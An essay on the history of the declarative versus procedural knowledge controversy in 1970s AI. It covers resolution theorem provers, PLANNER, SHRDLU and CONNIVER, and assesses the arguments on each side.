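# The declarative versus procedural knowledge controversy in AI and what it means for the design of reasoning systems

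## What do "declarative" and "procedural" mean for a machine?

In artificial intelligence, declarative knowledge is knowledge that a machine holds as statements, which can be true or false and which a separate reasoner can use for several purposes. Procedural knowledge consists of instructions or skills that produce behaviour when they run, and no part of the machine consults them as statements. Declarative knowledge is roughly like a street map, which serves for any journey but leaves the traveller to work out a route. Procedural knowledge is more like a list of directions to the station, which is quick to follow but only good for one trip.

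During the 1970s, AI researchers argued over whether most of a machine's knowledge should be declarative or procedural. They argued partly about speed and partly about what a builder could later read, correct and extend.

The terms resemble an older distinction in philosophy. In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, Gilbert Ryle (1945) separated knowing that something is the case from knowing how to do something, and objected that philosophers kept trying to reduce skill to knowledge of facts. Ryle imagined a clever chess player who teaches a stupid opponent every rule and tactical maxim. The opponent can recite them all but may still play stupidly, because applying a maxim at the right moment takes more than knowing it. If the missing ability were knowledge of another maxim, the opponent would have to know how to apply that one too, and so on without end.

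Philosophers still dispute whether Ryle was right. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued in 2001 that knowing how to swim means knowing, of some way of swimming, that you could swim that way yourself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* sets out the obvious objection that a pupil can learn this by watching a swimmer from the side of the pool and still be unable to swim. Defenders reply that the swimmer must grasp the fact in a distinctively practical way. One of them, Carlotta Pavese, models this practical grasp on a computer program, which breaks a task into operations the system can already perform. *Ryle vs. intellectualism* (Brandt, 2025) argues that the distinction between the two camps is less clear than most people assume. A machine's designer must still decide how to build the knowledge into the machine, even without settling this question.

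### One rule about blocks, in two forms

Take three toy blocks. A is on B, B is on C, and C is on the table. The machine has a record of these facts, and we want it to handle questions about which block is above which. One way is to add two sentences, in which x, y and z stand for any objects at all:

- If x is on y, then x is above y.
- If x is on y, and y is above z, then x is above z.

A logician would write them as On(x, y) → Above(x, y) and On(x, y) ∧ Above(y, z) → Above(x, z), where the arrow means "if ... then" and ∧ means "and". To determine whether A is above C, a reasoner combines "B is on C" with the first sentence and gets "B is above C". It then combines this with "A is on B" and the second sentence, and gets "A is above C".

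The other way is to write a procedure that walks down the stack from a given block:

1. Look up what the block rests on.
2. If that is the table, stop and answer "no".
3. If that is the block in question, stop and answer "yes".
4. Otherwise move down to that block and go back to step 1.

The procedure starts at A, finds B, moves down, finds C and returns "yes". It needs two look-ups and no decisions about what to do next.

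The sentences can also be used to answer a different question, "what is above C?" The reasoner leaves the upper place blank and looks for everything that fits, finding B by the first sentence and A by the second. It can use the same sentences to work out which block lies between A and C. The procedure cannot answer "what is above C?" because it needs a block to start from. A programmer could wrap it in a loop that tries every block in turn. That would take a minute here, but it is new code, and somebody has to see the need for it. The sentences' advantage depends partly on the reasoner, since one that could only check yes-or-no questions would do no better than the procedure.

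The procedure also depends on unstated assumptions. Step 1 assumes that a block rests on only one thing. If A lies across both B and a new block D that stands on the table, a walk that goes down through D will wrongly report that A is not above C. The two sentences still work without modification once the facts about D are added. Terry Winograd, one of the main participants in the dispute, made this general point in 1975. According to the blog post *Stanley on the Procedural/Declarative Distinction* (2012), he observed that the programmer's assumptions are "built in" to such a program and that the system never consults them.

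A hidden assumption can be useful, though. When asked whether C is above A, the procedure reaches the table and returns "no". No reasoner can derive "C is not above A" from the two sentences, because they give conditions under which one thing is above another but none under which it is not. The "no" depends on the assumption that the record of blocks is complete. A designer who prefers sentences must either add that assumption as another sentence or build the reasoner to treat whatever it fails to prove as false.

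Winograd (1974) used a similar example in *Five Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*. He wrote one rule about stacked blocks as a logical sentence, as a theorem in the style of PLANNER (a language whose rules specify how to pursue a goal), and as a production rule, which performs an action when its condition matches the current contents of memory.

### What the sentences leave out

The reasoner in the example is an inference engine, a general program that draws conclusions from stored statements. It contains nothing about blocks, so it can also work on sentences about family trees.

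Because the sentences are so general, they specify what follows from what but not which sentence to use next. Making that choice, and deciding the order of the machine's steps, is called control. In the walking procedure, the programmer settled control in advance by numbering the steps, but an engine working from the sentences has to settle it itself.

A search can go wrong even with only two sentences. Suppose two engines have the same sentences, and both use the longer one to show that A is above C. The first engine finds what A is on, which is B, and then checks whether B is above C. If it continues this way, its search repeats the procedure's walk down the stack almost step for step. The second engine starts at the other end, by looking for something that is above C. If it uses the longer sentence for that task too, and again starts at the same end, it has to find something above C in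 order to find something above C, so it never finishes. The programming language Prolog builds on this observation by fixing the order in which the machine tries its statements.

Larger collections cause a worse problem, the combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possibilities a search must try grows very rapidly. Suppose the engine can apply ten combinations of rule and fact at every step, and the proof it needs takes six steps. It might then have to try 10⁶, or a million, sequences. If adding statements raises the number of combinations to twenty per step, there are 20⁶, or 64 million, sequences. Nilsson (1987), in *Logic and Artificial Intelligence*, defended logic as a basis for AI but conceded that where knowledge permits many uses, a machine may have to try several of them, and the search takes time. Good engines prune heavily, so the raw count is a worst case, but no engine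 avoids the problem entirely.

### Four questions inside one contrast

So far "declarative" and "procedural" have looked like a single choice. They bundle together at least four questions:

- Does someone write the knowledge as sentences or as instructions?
- Can it be true or false?
- What decides when the machine uses it?
- Does it serve one purpose or many?

The block sentences and the walking procedure differ on every one of these questions, so the example is clear-cut. Other cases are declarative on some of the questions and procedural on others.

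Truth is the hardest of the four to pin down. An instruction such as "Go back to step 1" is neither true nor false, although a claim about what the whole procedure achieves can be either. A stored sentence is true or false only under an interpretation, which assigns an object to each name and a relation or property to each predicate, such as "Box" or "above". Without an interpretation, the marks in memory are not about anything. Nilsson pointed out that a designer who stores "every Box is Green" could as well have stored "every G011 is G023", since the familiar names help only the human reader. An interpretation that makes every stored sentence true is a model of the set. The designer has one such model in mind, while the machine works on the sentences purely as strings of symbols.

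The form in which a machine stores knowledge also doesn't settle whether that knowledge can be true or false. In a 1999 passage quoted in the blog post *Stanley on the Procedural/Declarative Distinction*, the psychologists Zoltan Dienes and Josef Perner asked how a programmer might give a machine the knowledge that all men are mortal. The programmer could store a general declaration for inference rules to consult, or write a special procedure that adds "this individual is mortal" whenever a human individual enters the database. Either way, the output is a statement that can be true or false. Stanley concluded that the AI distinction has no bearing on whether knowing how has true-or-false content. The blog post objects that a procedure can also end in a performance, such as stacking blocks, which can't be true or false. The objection seems right as far as it goes. Whether the stored item can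 be true or false is a separate question from whether the output can.

Control can be written declaratively too. Nilsson suggested storing advice to the engine as further sentences, for instance that the machine should prefer whichever of two possible inferences has the more general conclusion. A person can then read and amend this advice. A procedure can also be more general than a sentence. A routine that sorts a list serves thousands of unrelated programs, while a sentence such as "error 17 means that the paper tray is empty" may never have more than one use.

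Separating how knowledge is expressed from how its use is decided makes clear which of the two a criticism applies to. Demonstrating that a general prover has too many possibilities to search shows a fault in how the system decides to use its sentences, but it doesn't show that the knowledge should not have been expressed as sentences.

### Smith's hypothesis

The computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith gave the declarative idea its best-known general statement in 1982, in the prologue to his doctoral thesis at MIT. He called it the knowledge representation hypothesis, and Rapaport (2004), in *The Knowledge-Representation Hypothesis*, reproduces two wordings of it. According to the fuller one, any intelligent mechanical process will contain ingredients that meet two conditions. First, outside observers "naturally take" them to represent, in propositions, the knowledge that the process exhibits.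 Second, they play a "formal but causal and essential role" in producing the behaviour that shows this knowledge, whatever anyone takes them to mean. "Formal" here means that the process responds only to the shape of the ingredients, as Nilsson's machine does with its strings of symbols.

The second condition is the stricter one. Suppose the programmer puts the comment "a block is above whatever lies beneath it in the stack" at the top of the walking procedure. Any reader would take the comment to express what the program knows, but deleting it doesn't change how the program runs, so it meets the condition about observers and fails the one about causes. The longer of the two block sentences meets both conditions, because without it the engine can still show that B is above C but can no longer show that A is above C.

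The hypothesis is a claim about every intelligent process, which goes well beyond what the blocks example could support. Nilsson, who had good reason to welcome it, acknowledged that several successful AI systems did not represent their knowledge of the world as declarative sentences. People who reject the word "any" can still use the two conditions to test whether we can read a particular piece of text in a particular machine as knowledge, and whether the machine's behaviour depends on it.

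### Why the contrast is relative

Smith's thesis, *Procedural Reflection in Programming Languages Volume I* (1982), treats "declarative" and "procedural" as two aspects of the same symbols: what they stand for and what behaviour they produce. It argues for analysing each aspect independently and then relating the two. On that view, every stored item has both aspects, so it makes little sense to classify items permanently as one or the other.

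A computer may run the walking procedure, for example, with an interpreter, a program that reads another program's instructions one at a time and carries them out. The interpreter treats the four steps as data, looking them up much as the procedure looks up what A rests on. Another program could read the same steps to count the look-ups or translate the steps into a different language. The steps are still neither true nor false, but they now have several uses and other programs consult them, two features that were supposed to mark declarative knowledge. Conversely, data can be treated as procedures. Winograd described the "actor" approach of Carl Hewitt, PLANNER's inventor, which treats even the number 3 as a procedure that receives messages and sends replies.

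Statements do nothing until some procedure uses them. Ryle had made this argument about people, borrowing a puzzle from Lewis Carroll. A pupil understands an argument's premises and its conclusion but does not see that the conclusion follows. The teacher adds another premise, that if these premises are true, the conclusion is true. The pupil accepts that too and still does not see it. Adding more such premises will never help, because the pupil lacks the ability to make the inference. Ryle concluded that knowing a rule of inference is knowing how to do something. One reply from philosophers is that such a pupil never properly understood "if". A machine, in any case, needs running code that takes "P" and "if P then Q" and writes down "Q", because storing a description of that step as another sentence does not carry it out.

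Nilsson's example was a robot whose job is to paint boxes green. Its memory contains the sentences "everything blue is a box" and "G17 is blue". Its only rule for action is to paint an object if its memory contains a sentence of the form "X is a box". The robot doesn't paint G17, because its memory doesn't contain the sentence "G17 is a box". That sentence follows from the two it already has and adds no information about the world, but the robot can't act on it until some process writes it into memory.

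A designer therefore always builds a mixture, and Nilsson described the options as a spectrum. At the procedural end, the machinery that updates the memory and selects actions is highly specialised for one task and one environment. At the declarative end, that machinery is general, and the sentences contain everything specific to the application. Nilsson wanted to work close to the declarative end, and wrote in 1987 that nobody yet knew how close a designer could get while keeping the machine reasonably efficient.

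## How did the dispute begin and run its course?

The case for declarative knowledge began in November 1958, when John McCarthy, then at MIT, described a proposed program called the Advice Taker to a symposium in England. In *Programs with Common Sense*, McCarthy (1958) wanted a machine that people could improve merely by telling it things, even if they knew little or nothing about how the program worked or what it already knew. Earlier programs, such as the Logic Theory Machine of Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw, also manipulated formal sentences, but their builders had written the rules of thumb for finding a proof into the program itself, whereas McCarthy wanted those rules to be sentences too.

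McCarthy anticipated much of the later dispute when he compared two ways of giving instructions. He observed that we instruct computers mostly with orders, and people mostly with descriptions plus a few orders. Orders run faster and don't require the machine to know anything beforehand. Descriptions can build on what the machine already knows, and it can work out their consequences. Their sequence also matters less, so the instructor can add an afterthought.

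The paper's worked example is a trip to the airport by someone sitting at a desk at home. The program has sixteen premises, including "the car is at home" and rules about when one can walk or drive between two places. From these it deduces that walking to the car and then driving will get the person to the airport. Its last conclusion is an instruction to walk to the car, which it carries out.

McCarthy largely left open how the machine would pick those sixteen premises out of everything it knew, and how the deduction would then proceed. He warned that the program should never apply its deduction routine to all its knowledge at once, because that would take too long. Any intelligence in the Advice Taker would lie in the procedures that chose the premises. These two open questions were both about control, and they caused most of the trouble over the next fifteen years.

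McCarthy planned the system with Marvin Minsky, a colleague at MIT. In a progress report from the same period, they described it as a way to instruct a computer in declarative as well as imperative sentences. A decade later, the opposition to logic came mainly from Minsky's laboratory.

### Resolution turns logic into a problem solver

In 1965 the logician John Alan Robinson published resolution, an inference rule that lets a computer prove a statement by deriving a contradiction from its denial. The computer first rewrites everything as clauses. A clause is a list of alternatives, at least one of which must be true. For example, "If x is a man, then x is an animal" becomes "x is not a man, or x is an animal".

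A resolution step takes two clauses, one containing an alternative and the other its denial. The computer fills in variables so that the two match, removes both, and joins the rest into a new clause. The new clause follows from the original two because an alternative and its denial can't both be true, so at least one of the remaining alternatives must be true.

Cordell Green, at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in California, built a program called QA3 on this rule. Green, in *Theorem-Proving by Resolution as a Basis for Question-Answering Systems*, shows how QA3 answers "Who is an animal?" after a user has told it that Smith is a man and that every man is an animal. In words, the proof runs:

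1. Whatever y is, y is not an animal. (This is the denial of the claim that something is an animal.)
2. x is not a man, or x is an animal. (This is the stored rule.)
3. x is not a man. (This comes from resolving 1 with 2.)
4. Smith is a man. (This is the stored fact.)
5. Nothing is left. (This comes from resolving 3 with 4, with Smith for x.)

A clause with no alternatives can't be true, so the denial in line 1 must be false, and something is an animal. To find out which thing, Green attached a label, ANSWER(y), to line 1. The label plays no part in the reasoning, but its blank fills in along with the others, so by line 5 it reads ANSWER(Smith).

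Green's main argument for this machinery was its generality. A user could move QA3 to a new subject by changing the axioms, without changing the program. The method was also complete, meaning that if an answer followed from the axioms, the prover would find a proof given enough time and space. Several earlier systems, including one of Green's own, had missed short and reasonable deductions. Green conceded that special subroutines might be the best approach for a small, fixed class of questions about one subject.

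The guarantee of completeness sets no limit on how long a search can take, and QA3's replies reflected this. The program answered "insufficient information" if the search finished without proving or disproving the claim, and "no proof found" if it ran out of time or memory first. In the second case, a longer search might have succeeded.

The same prover could make plans. Green (1969), in *Application of Theorem Proving to Problem Solving*, gave each situation a name. An object is at place b in situation s₁. One axiom says that if the object is at b in any situation s, it will be at c in the situation push(b, c, s), which is the one that results from pushing it from b to c. Another axiom does the same for c and d. The user then asks whether there is a situation in which the object is at d, and the prover returns:

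push(c, d, push(b, c, s₁))

Read from the inside out, this is a plan to push the object to c and then to d. QA3 solved small puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi this way, wrote simple computer programs and planned actions for a simple robot. Green warned that users had to think carefully about how to express such problems in logic. Even so, Newell (1983) recalled in *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence* that for a time theorem provers seemed likely to be central to any general AI system.

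### Why the search exploded

In *The Early Years of Logic Programming* (1988), Robert Kowalski, a logician who worked on resolution at the University of Edinburgh, explains what went wrong by describing the provers available to Green as "intolerably redundant, combinatorially explosive, and unnatural in behavior".

A prover working backwards from A with the rule "A if B₁ and B₂ and B₃ and B₄ and B₅" has to establish all five conditions. Early versions of linear resolution, a method in which each step builds on the result of the last, would try the conditions in every possible order. Five conditions have 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 orders, and ten have 3,628,800. One order would have been enough, because they all lead to essentially the same proof. If one of the conditions is impossible to prove, the prover may repeat that failure many times.

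The solution was to pick one condition and work on it before turning to the others. Kowalski and Donald Kuehner built this into a method called SL-resolution in 1971, and other researchers found the same restriction independently. One of them, Donald Loveland, had helped to invent linear resolution and had earlier devised a different-looking method that never had the problem, though he didn't at first notice that the two were connected. Kowalski thinks most of Green's examples would have run much more successfully on the improved provers. If so, part of the case against logic rested on a fault that researchers had already fixed.

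The repair didn't solve the problem of relevance, though. A machine that has chosen which condition to work on still has to find which of its many facts and rules will help to prove it. Newell attributed the difficulty to the provers' treating every stored expression alike, whatever it meant, and to the apparent lack of any way to give them advice about how to solve a problem. McCarthy had hoped to make such advice possible.

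In 1974 Winograd estimated that doubling the number of facts squared a theorem prover's running time, so a search of a thousand steps would become one of a million. Systems at the time usually held fewer than a hundred facts, and often fewer than ten.

### PLANNER puts the advice into the rules

Carl Hewitt, at MIT, published the design of PLANNER in 1969. It starts from the observation that a logical sentence can do several different jobs. Hewitt (2011), in *Middle History of Logic Programming*, and Kowalski both list four procedures that a programmer could get out of "A if B":

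- To show A, show B.
- To show not-B, show not-A.
- When B becomes known, add A.
- When not-A becomes known, add not-B.

The sentence itself licenses all four and recommends none of them. In PLANNER, the programmer chooses. A consequent theorem waits for a goal, as in the first two procedures, and an antecedent theorem waits for a new fact, as in the last two. ("Theorem" is PLANNER's word for a stored rule, whether or not anyone has proved it.)

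Winograd's lectures include a short consequent theorem for putting one block on another. Its pattern is (ON X Y), and it sets four goals in order:

1. Clear the top of Y.
2. Grasp X.
3. Move to Y.
4. Let go of X.

Suppose blocks A and B are on the table, block C is on top of B, and the program's goal is to put A on B. An ordinary program would call a subroutine by name, but a PLANNER program posts the goal (ON A B), and the system searches an index for theorems whose patterns match it. Programmers call this pattern-directed invocation. When the system finds a theorem with the pattern (ON X Y), it sets X to A and Y to B and starts on the theorem's first goal.

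Block B doesn't have a clear top, so the system looks for a theorem that can clear it. Winograd's *A Procedural Model of Language Understanding* describes such a procedure, which checks whether the block is supporting anything, gets rid of whatever it finds, and repeats this until nothing is left. Here it moves C to the table. The arm then grasps A, moves to B and lets go. When the system records that A is on B, this triggers an antecedent theorem that erases the record that B has a clear top.

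The order of the four goals encodes knowledge about one-handed robots. If the arm grasped A first, it would have to put A down to move C, and would then reach B holding nothing. A general prover could work out the right order from axioms about hands and blocks, but only by searching, which the PLANNER programmer has done in advance.

A goal may fit several theorems. The same page of the lectures has a second theorem with the pattern (ON X Y), which says that X is on Y if X is on some Z and Z is on Y. This theorem doesn't help move A, and it can fall into the same endless loop as the second engine in the earlier blocks example. The programmer can attach a list of recommendations to the goal, naming the theorem to use or giving hints for choosing one. Without such a list, the system backtracks: it picks one possibility, follows it until it fails, then returns to the most recent choice and tries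 the next option there. Hewitt explains that PLANNER used backtracking, which stores only one possibility at a time, because computers were slow and had very little memory.

### SHRDLU

PLANNER became known mainly through SHRDLU, the program Winograd wrote at MIT for his doctoral thesis. Winograd, Gerald Sussman and Eugene Charniak had implemented a subset of PLANNER called Micro-Planner, and SHRDLU used it to converse in English about toy blocks. A simulated arm moved the blocks on a screen while the user typed. The program took about 10 to 15 seconds to answer a sentence.

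SHRDLU kept simple facts, such as which block supports which, as statements in a database. Most of the rest of its knowledge was procedural, including the meanings of words. It turned the phrase "a red cube which supports a pyramid" into five goals:

1. Find a block, X₁.
2. Check that X₁ is red.
3. Check that its sides are equal.
4. Find a pyramid, X₂.
5. Check that X₁ supports X₂.

If a check failed, the system backtracked and tried another block or pyramid. The same five lines could find a suitable object or test one already chosen.

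The program could also explain its actions, up to a point. When it had to grasp block B1 while holding B2, Winograd shows that its unfinished goals formed a stack:

- Grasp B1.
- Get rid of B2.
- Put B2 on the table.
- Put B2 at a particular location.
- Move the hand to the matching position.

If a user asked "Why did you put B2 on the table?", the program looked one level up its stack of goals and answered "To get rid of it". If the user asked "why" again, it moved further up, to the goal of grasping B1. For a "how" question, it moved down the stack and listed the smaller steps.

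SHRDLU could accept new information in sentences, as the Advice Taker was meant to do. In Winograd's sample dialogue, the user claims to own every block that isn't red but nothing that supports a pyramid. SHRDLU writes new procedures for working out what the user owns. When the user asks "do I own the box?", it answers "no", because the box holds a pyramid.

In the same dialogue, the user asked SHRDLU whether a pyramid can support a pyramid, and it replied that it didn't know. The scene contained no example, and Winograd noted that SHRDLU could not examine the details of its own programs, even though they determined what it could do. When the user then told it to stack up two pyramids, it tried, failed, and replied "I can't". The procedures for moving blocks in effect contained the answer to the question, but SHRDLU could only use them by running them.

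Winograd deliberately chose a tiny domain, the blocks world, but his program still gave the procedural side a working example. He also wrote that resolution might be totally inapplicable in complex situations because it would require astronomical amounts of processing. Kowalski thought Winograd's thesis was probably the most eloquent and influential part of the attack on logic.

### CONNIVER and the trouble with backtracking

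Winograd liked that PLANNER hid its loops, because a description of a red cube could then look as simple in the program as in English. Sussman, who had helped implement the language, came to think that hiding them was a mistake. In *Why Conniving is Better than Planning*, Sussman and Drew McDermott argued that automatic backtracking encouraged inefficient algorithms and concealed from users what was happening. They added that PLANNER's primitives were less powerful than their names suggested.

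The five goals for the red cube show how this can happen. In a scene with ten red cubes and ten pyramids, where no cube supports a pyramid, the system tries each cube with every pyramid and makes a hundred checks before giving up. Swapping the last two goals would fix this, because the system would first look up what each cube supports and find nothing to test. But the problem is hard to see in the code because the programmer never wrote a loop.

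Hewitt repeats a worse example from Scott Fahlman, who worked on robot planning at MIT. In Lisp, the language underneath Micro-Planner, the symbol NIL stood for both "false" and the empty list. Micro-Planner's implementers also made NIL the signal to backtrack. Programmers often wrote loops that processed a list one item at a time until it was empty. When a loop reached the end of its list, the interpreter encountered NIL, treated it as a failure, and began undoing all the loop's work.

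Sussman and McDermott's alternative, CONNIVER, gave these decisions back to the programmer. A CONNIVER program could suspend one line of investigation, work on another, and return to the first with its state intact. *Why Conniving is Better*, an earlier version of their paper, argues more generally that a language's built-in structures make some algorithms easier to write than others, so a good language should discourage structures that lead to bad algorithms.

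The MIT group had objected to resolution because it used a single search method for every problem. PLANNER's backtracking was also a single search method, used whenever the programmer gave no advice, so it had some of the same drawbacks. CONNIVER addressed them by automating less. Pat Hayes, a logician who had worked with Kowalski at Edinburgh, called this "something of a retrograde step" and asked what CONNIVER's semantics were. It had become harder to say what a program meant apart from what it did. Hewitt was also sceptical, and after late 1972 he dropped PLANNER to work on actors, the message-passing procedures described earlier.

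### MIT against Stanford and Edinburgh

By 1970 the two approaches were based at different institutions. Minsky and Seymour Papert led the procedural camp at MIT, and PLANNER was important enough to them that they gave it the first section after the introduction in their *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971* (Minsky and Papert, 1970). ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, paid for much of American AI. On the declarative side, McCarthy had moved to Stanford, Green was nearby at SRI, and Edinburgh had the strongest group in Britain working on resolution.

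The camps met at a workshop in Edinburgh in the summer of 1970. Maarten van Emden, who later worked with Kowalski, described the meeting in a recollection that Hewitt quotes. Papert had announced a paper called "The Irrelevance of Resolution", then telegraphed on alternate days that he was coming and that he was not. Sussman, still a student, appeared in his place and had to tell a room of resolution experts that their approach was misguided. Papert arrived by taxi just as Sussman was finishing, and gave the talk again from a seat in the audience. Van Emden, who had skipped Sussman's version, remembered the effect on the resolution researchers as traumatic, partly because of "a sense that these barbarians had a point".

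Hayes learned about PLANNER on a visit to Stanford and thought it was obviously doing deduction. Back in Edinburgh, Hayes wanted to rewrite a half-finished book with Kowalski to take account of PLANNER. Hayes also wrote a paper with Bruce Anderson, *The Logician's Folly*, in which they attacked the idea of one uniform proof procedure. Hayes later published a well-known defence of logic, so the attack was on a way of using logic, not logic itself.

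Other researchers also drew on both sides. SRI, where Green had built QA3, developed a PLANNER-like language called QA4. Winograd moved to Stanford, and by 1974 he was telling an audience in Tokyo that programs and formal logic were opposite poles, with programs efficient and logic general, and that researchers needed to find the right trade-offs between them. Describing the dispute as MIT against Stanford and Edinburgh fits the most outspoken participants reasonably well, but it doesn't reliably show what any one researcher believed.

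Kowalski writes that by 1972 or 1973 most North American researchers considered resolution long discredited, and that those in Edinburgh who kept working on it became increasingly isolated. In 1973 James Lighthill's report for the British research council severely criticised AI, though it mentioned SHRDLU favourably. Kowalski found like-minded researchers in Marseille, where Alain Colmerauer's group was using logic to process French, and he obtained a NATO grant for exchange visits despite what he calls a "hostile potential referee". The logic-based language Prolog came out of this contact.

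### Two accounts of what PLANNER was

Hewitt and Kowalski have never agreed about how PLANNER relates to resolution. Kowalski remembers trying to convince Hewitt that PLANNER was similar to SL-resolution. Hewitt replies that PLANNER was a rejection of the whole resolution approach, and that SL-resolution does not allow reasoning forwards from new facts.

They differ less on the mechanism than they seem to. Kowalski writes in his own article that linear resolution covers only the first two of the four procedures listed above, and that the other two need a different form. The similarity therefore holds for consequent theorems, such as the one that put A on B, but not for antecedent theorems, such as the one that erased the statement that B's top was clear. It also does not extend to the recommendations and explicit sequences of actions, which were the reason for having PLANNER.

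Hewitt and Kowalski also disagree about who deserves credit for the ideas in Prolog. Hewitt calls it "basically a subset of Planner". Kowalski says that critics who saw it as a reinvention of PLANNER missed the new idea, that logic could be a general-purpose programming language without Lisp underneath. Hewitt's notes include a passage in which Colmerauer and Philippe Roussel, who built Prolog in Marseille, say that PLANNER had little influence on their research. This is evidence against direct copying, but PLANNER's ideas may still have reached them through Kowalski, who had studied it closely.

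Their largest disagreement is about theory. Kowalski most values the discovery that "computation could be subsumed by deduction". Hewitt says that this is false in general. When several processes send messages to the same machine at once, nobody can deduce beforehand which will arrive first, yet what the machine does next may depend on it. Hewitt reports Kowalski's reply that he meant the standard notion of computability, for which logical rules are sufficient. Both can be right, because Kowalski's claim is about what a machine can calculate from a given input, while Hewitt's is about machines whose inputs keep arriving in an unpredictable order.

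Hewitt and Kowalski are both defending their own work, and Kowalski admits that his account is "unavoidably biased". Hewitt sometimes makes his opponents' position sound more extreme than it was. He says, citing Green, that the resolution camp regarded procedural knowledge as "cheating", but Green's paper on question answering recommended special subroutines for narrow tasks.

### Newell's verdict

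Newell dates the controversy from 1970 to 1980 and says it resumed in 1980 with Prolog. He warns that his dates are highly approximate and that he was a partisan in some of the history. He had helped develop systems built from production rules, though, so he belonged to neither main camp.

Newell considered the arguments "largely inconclusive". Both sides had flaws that further work would not remove, because every computation needs both declarative and procedural representations. The dispute nonetheless had an enormous effect on research. Very little work on theorem proving continued, and most of it avoided resolution. A family of new languages appeared, including PLANNER, CONNIVER and QA4. Few people used them for long, and Newell thought their main contribution was conceptual. The MIT group later promoted Minsky's frames, which store knowledge in larger units than single logical clauses.

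It's harder to say how much of this the arguments caused. Newell cautioned that an intellectual issue is at best a visible sign of what many scientists have come to believe, and that it is generally illegitimate to call it a cause. Theorem provers had already failed on all but trivial tasks by the time the dispute began, and that alone would have driven people away. The procedural camp offered them an alternative with a working demonstration. When Newell was writing in the early 1980s, the main American laboratories gave Prolog very little attention, and he thought the outcome of the second round was far from clear.

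## What were the arguments, and which hold up?

Newell's judgement that the arguments were largely inconclusive is fair to the dispute as a whole, but the individual arguments vary considerably in quality. Some address questions of form (whether a builder writes knowledge as sentences or as instructions), some address control, and others address meaning (what a stored item is about and what would make it true). Researchers often used an argument about one of these questions to settle another. An argument holds up if it still favours statements or procedures after we separate the questions.

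### Winograd's two comparisons

In his 1974 lectures, Winograd rated several ways of representing knowledge on efficiency, generality, modularity and naturalness. A representation is modular if people can add a fact without working out how it connects to everything else, and natural if people find it easy to write in.

Logic was modular and general but inefficient. Each fact holds regardless of what else is in the system, and the notation suits any subject. Programs were more efficient, because no time is spent deciding what to do next and a well-structured program doesn't slow down as it grows. But changing one subroutine can disrupt every other routine that relies on it, and a program can only do what its programmer planned for. Winograd thought the naturalness of logic was a matter of taste, and that those who found it natural were usually mathematicians. Even so, he considered it much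 easier to say "all dogs are animals" than to write a program that makes good use of the fact.

To illustrate the trouble with programs, he imagined an office assistant that writes them, including one that prints the heading of a day's schedule. The program receives the date as a number such as 032274, for 22 March 1974. It divides by 10,000, drops the remainder and gets 3, so it prints "March". If the dates start arriving in the order year, month, day, the same line gets 74, which isn't a valid month. The line depends on the order of the digits, but that order isn't stated in it. A person could explain the change to a human assistant in one sentence, but a programmer has to find every line that relies on the old order.

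Winograd returned to the comparison a year later in *Frame Representations and the Declarative/Procedural Controversy*. Bobrow's *Dimensions of Representation* (1975) summarises the paper's arguments. Declarative languages are economical because one piece of knowledge has many uses, and people find them easier to understand and communicate. Procedures make it easy to include control information and to describe processes. Winograd saw both sets of advantages as a matter of modularity versus interaction. Modular pieces are easy to change one at a time, while pieces written to work closely together can do a job quickly but are likely to be disturbed when one of them changes.

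The second comparison is more useful because the tension it describes can arise within either form. A programmer who takes care can write routines that depend very little on each other, and axioms written carelessly may work only as a set.

### What statements offer

The argument that one fact can serve many uses is strongest where the builder can't foresee what people will ask. A programmer who embeds a fact in procedures has to write it again for each new use, and if the fact changes, someone has to track down every copy.

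The usual reply is that storing a fact once doesn't make it quick to use in every way. Drew McDermott worried that an efficient representation suits only one use, so that a fact with two uses "would have to be represented twice". Bobrow and Stefik (1987), in *Searching Beyond Reason*, answered that people can enter the fact in one form and the system can produce the others and keep them consistent. They called this knowledge compilation, which means turning statements into a form that answers certain questions faster by doing some of the work beforehand. I think the argument for storing a fact once holds up, but it only supports writing the fact once as a statement, and the machine may run on a different form.

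The claim that people can add facts separately is harder to assess. In *Representation of Knowledge*, Barr and Davidson (1980) extend modularity to changing and deleting items, and require that each addition, change or deletion have clearly limited effects on what the system knows. Statements seem ideal for this, since "Fido is a dog" is true or false whatever else is in the machine's memory.

Bobrow gives an example in which the independence breaks down. Suppose a system contains the statements that all birds can fly, that an ostrich is a bird, and that ostriches can't fly. People can accept all three without trouble, but in classical logic the contradiction allows the machine to prove anything. The first two statements imply that ostriches can fly, from which it follows that either ostriches can fly or the moon is made of cheese. Since ostriches can't fly, the machine can then conclude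 that the moon is made of cheese.

A designer can tell the system to consult specific facts before general ones, or can reinterpret "all" as "all, unless I tell you about an exception". Either repair works for ostriches, but Bobrow points out that standard proof procedures no longer apply. With either repair, a new statement about ostriches also changes what the system concludes from an old statement about birds. Even a harmless addition gives the search more possibilities to try.

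Bobrow and Stefik concluded that a single representation to which people can simply add knowledge is "a bit of a pipe dream". They noted that people had hoped for the same from production rules and been disappointed. They wrote that "it takes knowledge to add knowledge", meaning that someone has to know where a new piece belongs.

This argument holds for meaning but not for control. A person can usually check whether a new statement is true without reading the others, but can't tell from the statement alone how adding it will affect the machine's behavior. Being able to check each statement separately is still an advantage, because a new line in the middle of a subroutine can rarely be checked on its own.

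The claim that people can read statements also has two parts. The first is that they can read the text itself. Winograd's remark about taste applies here, since sentences in logic are readable to people who have learned to read them. The second is that people can follow how the machine reached an answer. Bobrow contrasts a formal proof, where all the supporting facts can be inspected, with the simulator inside SOPHIE, a program that answered questions about electronic circuits. The simulator guesses the voltages in a circuit, measures the errors and tries again until the values are consistent. The user gets the final voltages with no justification and has to trust that somebody debugged the program.

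Procedural systems can also record their reasoning. SHRDLU answered "why" questions by reading its stack of goals. Bobrow describes a 1975 design of Winograd's that combined a fast compiled procedure, which left no trace, with a declarative description of the same procedure. If the fast version hit an unexpected problem, the system could repeat the task more carefully using the description. Whether people can follow a machine's reasoning therefore depends on what the system records and on how long the record is, since few people will inspect a proof with ten thousand steps even though they could.

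Proofs have one advantage over an ordinary record. Hewitt (1986), in *Metacritique of Mcdermott's Critique of Pure Reason*, acknowledged that someone can check a proof from its text alone, at a different time and place, without knowing how anyone found it. The checker doesn't have to trust the program that did the searching. This is a significant concession from PLANNER's inventor, who had spent years opposing the logical approach. The advantage depends on the steps being statements connected by definite rules, so it still holds as an argument for that form.

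### Truth as a standard of correctness

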